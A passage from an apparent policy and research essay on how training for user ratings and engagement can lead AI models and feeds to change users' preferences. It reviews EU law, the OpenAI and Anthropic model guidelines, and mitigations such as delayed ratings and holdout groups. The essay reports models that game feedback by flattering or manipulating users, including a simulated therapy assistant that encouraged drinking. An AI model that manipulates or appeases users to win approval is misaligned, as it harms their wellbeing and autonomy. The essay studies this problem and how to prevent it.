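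In most of these cases people gave the higher ratings straight away, so training could reward the behaviour even if nobody's preferences changed, as in the simulated therapy conversations. Cheng and colleagues think optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasing their users.

Nobody compared ratings of biased and unbiased writing assistants. But people accepted more suggestions when they already shared the assistant's opinion, and a company can easily count accepted suggestions. If it trained the assistant on that count, agreeing with writers would raise the score. Gradually shifting their opinions toward the assistant's would also raise it, in principle. No trial has tested whether training would lead an assistant to shift writers' opinions in this way.

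The trial of friendly chatbots is the best evidence so far that changing people's preferences could itself be profitable. A developer who looked only at first-session ratings would overestimate how much people keep enjoying a warm chatbot. Collecting ratings for a month would reveal most of that mistake, because the friendly chatbots' lead in ratings shrank by 62%. Counting return visits over the same month could make things worse, because the people who enjoyed their chatbot a little less each week also became more inclined to seek out AI companionship. If they act on that inclination, a company that trains for long-term retention has an influence incentive to make its users attached.

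## How laws, company rules and training methods limit influence on users

Companies that gain from users' attachment to a chatbot still face legal limits on how they create it. In the European Union, the most direct limit is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

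### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The ban applies when someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system and three further conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect of those techniques is to materially distort people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
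- That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm.

The Commission doesn't read the word "purposefully" as requiring intent. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they game RLHF. The simulated therapy assistant that learned to encourage drinking would therefore meet the first condition, even though nobody intended it to learn this. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Commission also classes personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when they are based on transparent algorithms, user preferences and user controls.

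A distortion has to be substantial. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but can consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" calls for a comparison with what people would have done without the manipulation, much as researchers ask how someone would have developed without a feed. The legal test is easier to meet in one respect, because authorities only need to show that the technique was capable of distorting behaviour.

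According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Few people who use a feed understand how it may affect their behaviour. The guidelines mention that a system can impair how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Article itself refers to a decision. If a feed makes someone admire gamblers but they never place a bet, it is hard to identify a decision that harmed them.

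The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Harm that builds up slowly also counts. A companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour could qualify, but an app that uses a human-like manner to increase engagement would not if it causes no serious harm or unhealthy dependence. In the four-week trial of friendly chatbots, attachment grew while emotional health stayed the same, so the trial alone would be weak evidence of a breach.

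Changing a preference is therefore not enough to violate the ban, even if the company does it deliberately and in secret. The Commission's clearest example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. The same reasoning would probably exempt a chatbot that exaggerated a gambler's losses to prevent a relapse. Many philosophers would say that both chatbots wronged the people they helped, but the ban covers such wrongs only where significant harm is at least likely.

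The opera viewer's feed is lawful under this test because the viewer lost nothing. The gambling viewer has a better case because they lost savings and the feed showed them far more wins than gamblers really have. Each clip was genuine, but the Commission draws on consumer law, under which accurate information can still mislead through the way it is presented. The company would probably reply that it did not intend its ranking to manipulate anyone and that the pattern was incidental. The outcome might then depend on whether the company had checked for the problem, which is close to Klenk's view that manipulation consists in carelessness.

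Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, again only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include services that use addictive reward schedules to keep young people dependent, which it distinguishes from legitimate efforts to increase engagement. The law therefore does not treat training for engagement as a harm in itself.

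### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms whether or not they manipulate anyone. As Trattner explains, Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Neither article gives users a general right to reset their feeds.

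These duties give people information and a way to opt out, which helps those who want to leave more than those whose preferences have already changed. On X, people who switched to the chronological feed kept following the accounts they had added while using the algorithmic one, and their opinions didn't move back.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission has used this duty against addictive design, opening proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw a programme in its Lite app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's main app breached the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and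 its highly personalised recommender. The preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and TikTok can contest it.

In these proceedings the Commission treats influence as a risk that a company must manage. The Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed changed a particular person's preferences, or decide whether the new preferences are worse. This makes the standard vaguer, because the term "wellbeing" doesn't specify how much compulsive use is too much.

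The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further for children, recommending complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback buttons with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform protects minors adequately. A further law, the Digital Fairness Act, is in preparation and may cover unfair personalisation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, complying with the Digital Services Act can also help a company show that it has complied with the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

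### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to user feedback. It warns that a model that optimises for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't foresee, and that one that privately decides what they "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. The model should instead consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they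 might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of a user's decision as the user's actual decision.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written for its model Claude. Its test for dependence is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, doing all the work for them is not acceptable. Claude may give emotional support, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for real value and not out of compulsion. The chatbot trial measured a similar difference, between liking and wanting.

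Anthropic thus asks whether users would endorse their reliance on reflection, while OpenAI lets them choose once they are better informed. Suppose someone has let an assistant write every message to their partner for six months and now distrusts their own words. Under OpenAI's approach, the assistant can mention this drawback, and the user may choose to carry on. Under Anthropic's, Claude has to judge whether the user would endorse the reliance on reflection. They might, because six months of it have changed what they think they can do. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, and the angry email is easier to judge than this case.

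Anthropic's text partly guards against this problem by telling Claude to draw on accumulated human wisdom, by which flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are considered corrosive. Those standards apply even when the user is content. However, Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations feeling better off, and in the chatbot trial, that feeling was poor evidence of lasting benefit.

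Less is known about how either document affects training. Anthropic says the constitution is crucial to training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the behaviour may not always match it. Sharma and colleagues found that one Anthropic preference model neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the January 2026 constitution, so their test can't show whether the new text has helped.

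OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect its revised Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out simply maximising time on site, but someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. If users' ratings decide it, training can still reward a model for changing users' preferences.

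### Ratings given later

The simplest change to training is to ask for the rating later. With hindsight feedback, someone who quit their job on an assistant's advice rates the conversation a week later, once they know what happened. An answer that got 9 out of 10 at the time might now get 2, and training would make such answers less likely. This method treats bad influence as a harm, measured by the person's later judgement.

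People who regretted their actions gave their Claude conversations low ratings, while people who had adopted false beliefs gave theirs high ratings. This suggests that hindsight ratings work well for catching harmful actions but poorly for catching changes in how people judge. They can even reward such changes, just as the final objective rewards a feed for converting Bob. Asking for ratings after telling people how the system had influenced them would only partly solve this.

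Waiting 30 days for a rating also slows development. Cursor releases a new coding model as often as every five hours, so 144 newer versions could be out by the time the rating arrives. Many other things happen to a person in a month, which makes it hard to tell which reply caused a bad outcome.

A company can instead keep immediate ratings and add a weight for long-term satisfaction:

score = (1 − w) × satisfaction now + w × satisfaction in six months

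The main evidence for this is the chatbot trial, in which warmth appealed to users less over time than their first-session ratings suggested. Companies rarely want to wait six months, so they look for early behaviour that predicts later outcomes, as Meta did with heart reactions. If they predict retention, they are using a poor substitute for satisfaction.

A high weight on the future can also create an influence incentive. Suppose one feed doesn't change people's tastes and scores 6 both now and later. Another promotes a new genre and scores 5 now, then 9 once people have come to love it. The first feed has the higher total when w is 0.2 (6.0 to 5.8), but the second does when w is 0.3 (6.2 to 6.0). The calculation is the same whether the new genre is opera or gambling, as long as users end up equally satisfied. Like hindsight feedback, this method counts influence as a harm only if it leaves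 people less satisfied.

### Groups kept off the system

None of those ratings shows what people would have wanted without the system. A company can find this out by randomly keeping some users on a version without personalisation, or on an assistant not trained on user feedback, and comparing their wants and wellbeing with everyone else's.

The groups need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, each group needs about

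n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. A shift as large as the one on X, 0.12 standard deviations, requires about 1,090 people per group. One as small as the fall in polarization in the re-ranking experiments, 0.03, requires about 17,400. That is under 0.005% of a service with 400 million users.

Choosing whom to include is the more serious difficulty. Taking the algorithm away from people who have used it for years would repeat the design that found no effect on X, so the comparison group should be new users who go without the algorithm from their first day. Some may find the service worse and leave, which would bias the comparison unless researchers keep surveying them. The comparison also doesn't account for the algorithm's effect on what people post, or for habits that a rival app would have instilled anyway.

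The non-profiling option under Article 38 can't replace random assignment, because people who choose it differ from those who don't.

With a comparison group, a company can treat influence as a risk and investigate a large gap between the group and other users before anyone has called it a harm. The group is also the best protection against judgements that the system has influenced, because the system has influenced its members much less. If 80% of gambling viewers approve of their new habit and only 10% of the comparison group would want it, the company has good reason to distrust the viewers' approval. But the same gap might appear for opera, because people who have never heard much of it don't know what they are missing, so the comparison doesn't settle which group is right.

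### Users' wishes and controls

Ashton and Franklin propose asking people what they want to want, which gives the system a standard that it didn't produce itself. If someone says they would like to develop or drop an interest, a feed could raise or lower the score of matching items. Under this method, steering people against their stated wish is wrong, even if they come to enjoy the result. Unlike a penalty on preference shifts, the method would help a gambler who wants to quit.

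No large trial has tested this method, and people's answers may also be inconsistent, as they were in the kidney experiment. It works badly if the system has already influenced what people want. Keeping the oldest answer guards against that but can hold people to an aim they no longer have. A reasonable compromise is to let people tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after a delay, so that a gambler who asks for a higher limit at two in the morning gets it only if they still want it the following week.

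User controls require the user to act. Facebook's tools of 13 October 2026 use a language model to interpret requests in ordinary language, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. But the system combines the request with its existing signals. In an invented example, a request for no gambling lowers the score of gambling clips by 3 points, and each gambling clip the user watches afterwards raises it by 0.5, so watching six cancels the request. TikTok likewise says that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. After a reset, Instagram starts personalising again based on what the user does next.

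Trattner proposes giving explicit instructions a fixed meaning. If someone pauses a topic for a month, it should stay paused for the whole month, even if they read a related article. Requests to "show less" could remain adaptable. Auditors could then check whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often, compared with a suitable baseline. Trattner adds that passing these tests wouldn't show that the controls improve mental health or cure polarization.

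When protection relies on user controls, influence counts as wrong only if it overrides a user's instruction, so influence that nobody objects to goes unnoticed. For example, the gambling viewer in month six is proud of the habit and has no reason to open the settings. Controls also don't help the many people who never look for them. Safe defaults matter more than controls for both groups.

### Training without user feedback

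The most drastic option is to leave users' reactions out of the reward. Developers can train an assistant on paid annotators' judgements and written principles, and use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only to find faults. This treats influence as a risk and removes the reward for it, so developers don't have to identify which preference changes are bad.

The simulated therapy conversations and the withdrawn GPT-4o update are fairly good evidence for caution about training on user feedback. Flattery can also sway annotators, but a model can't easily tailor it to an annotator it has no information about.

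Training a model on averaged feedback can serve people with unusual needs poorly. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a few thousand annotators can't represent billions of users. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea proposes that models learn continually from each person's ratings, edits and engagement, but accepts that this could lead to manipulation and lock people into their existing values, and so also proposes fixed safety limits on personalisation. Such limits could stop a model from recommending heroin, but wouldn't detect a slow change in someone's taste for reassurance.

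As a middle course, a company can have the assistant follow requests made in the conversation, such as a request for short answers, without rewarding the model for that user's approval. This keeps much of the benefit of personalisation, though the assistant will miss preferences that people don't think to mention.

Feeds are harder than assistants to separate from user feedback, because most of them choose what to show by predicting clicks and watch time. Even for assistants, removing thumbs ratings from the reward is not enough if the company then launches whichever version has the best retention. Selection of this kind can bring back long-run incentives, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, so a rule that keeps user feedback out of the reward has to cover launch decisions too.

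Training on annotators' ratings doesn't depend on users' later judgement, so a model can't raise its reward by influencing it. The model can still change what users want as a side effect, and a company that has stopped using their feedback may be slow to notice. Annotators' standards can change too. Many annotators presumably use assistants at home, and if years of reassurance have changed what they consider a good answer, their ratings will pass that change on to the model.
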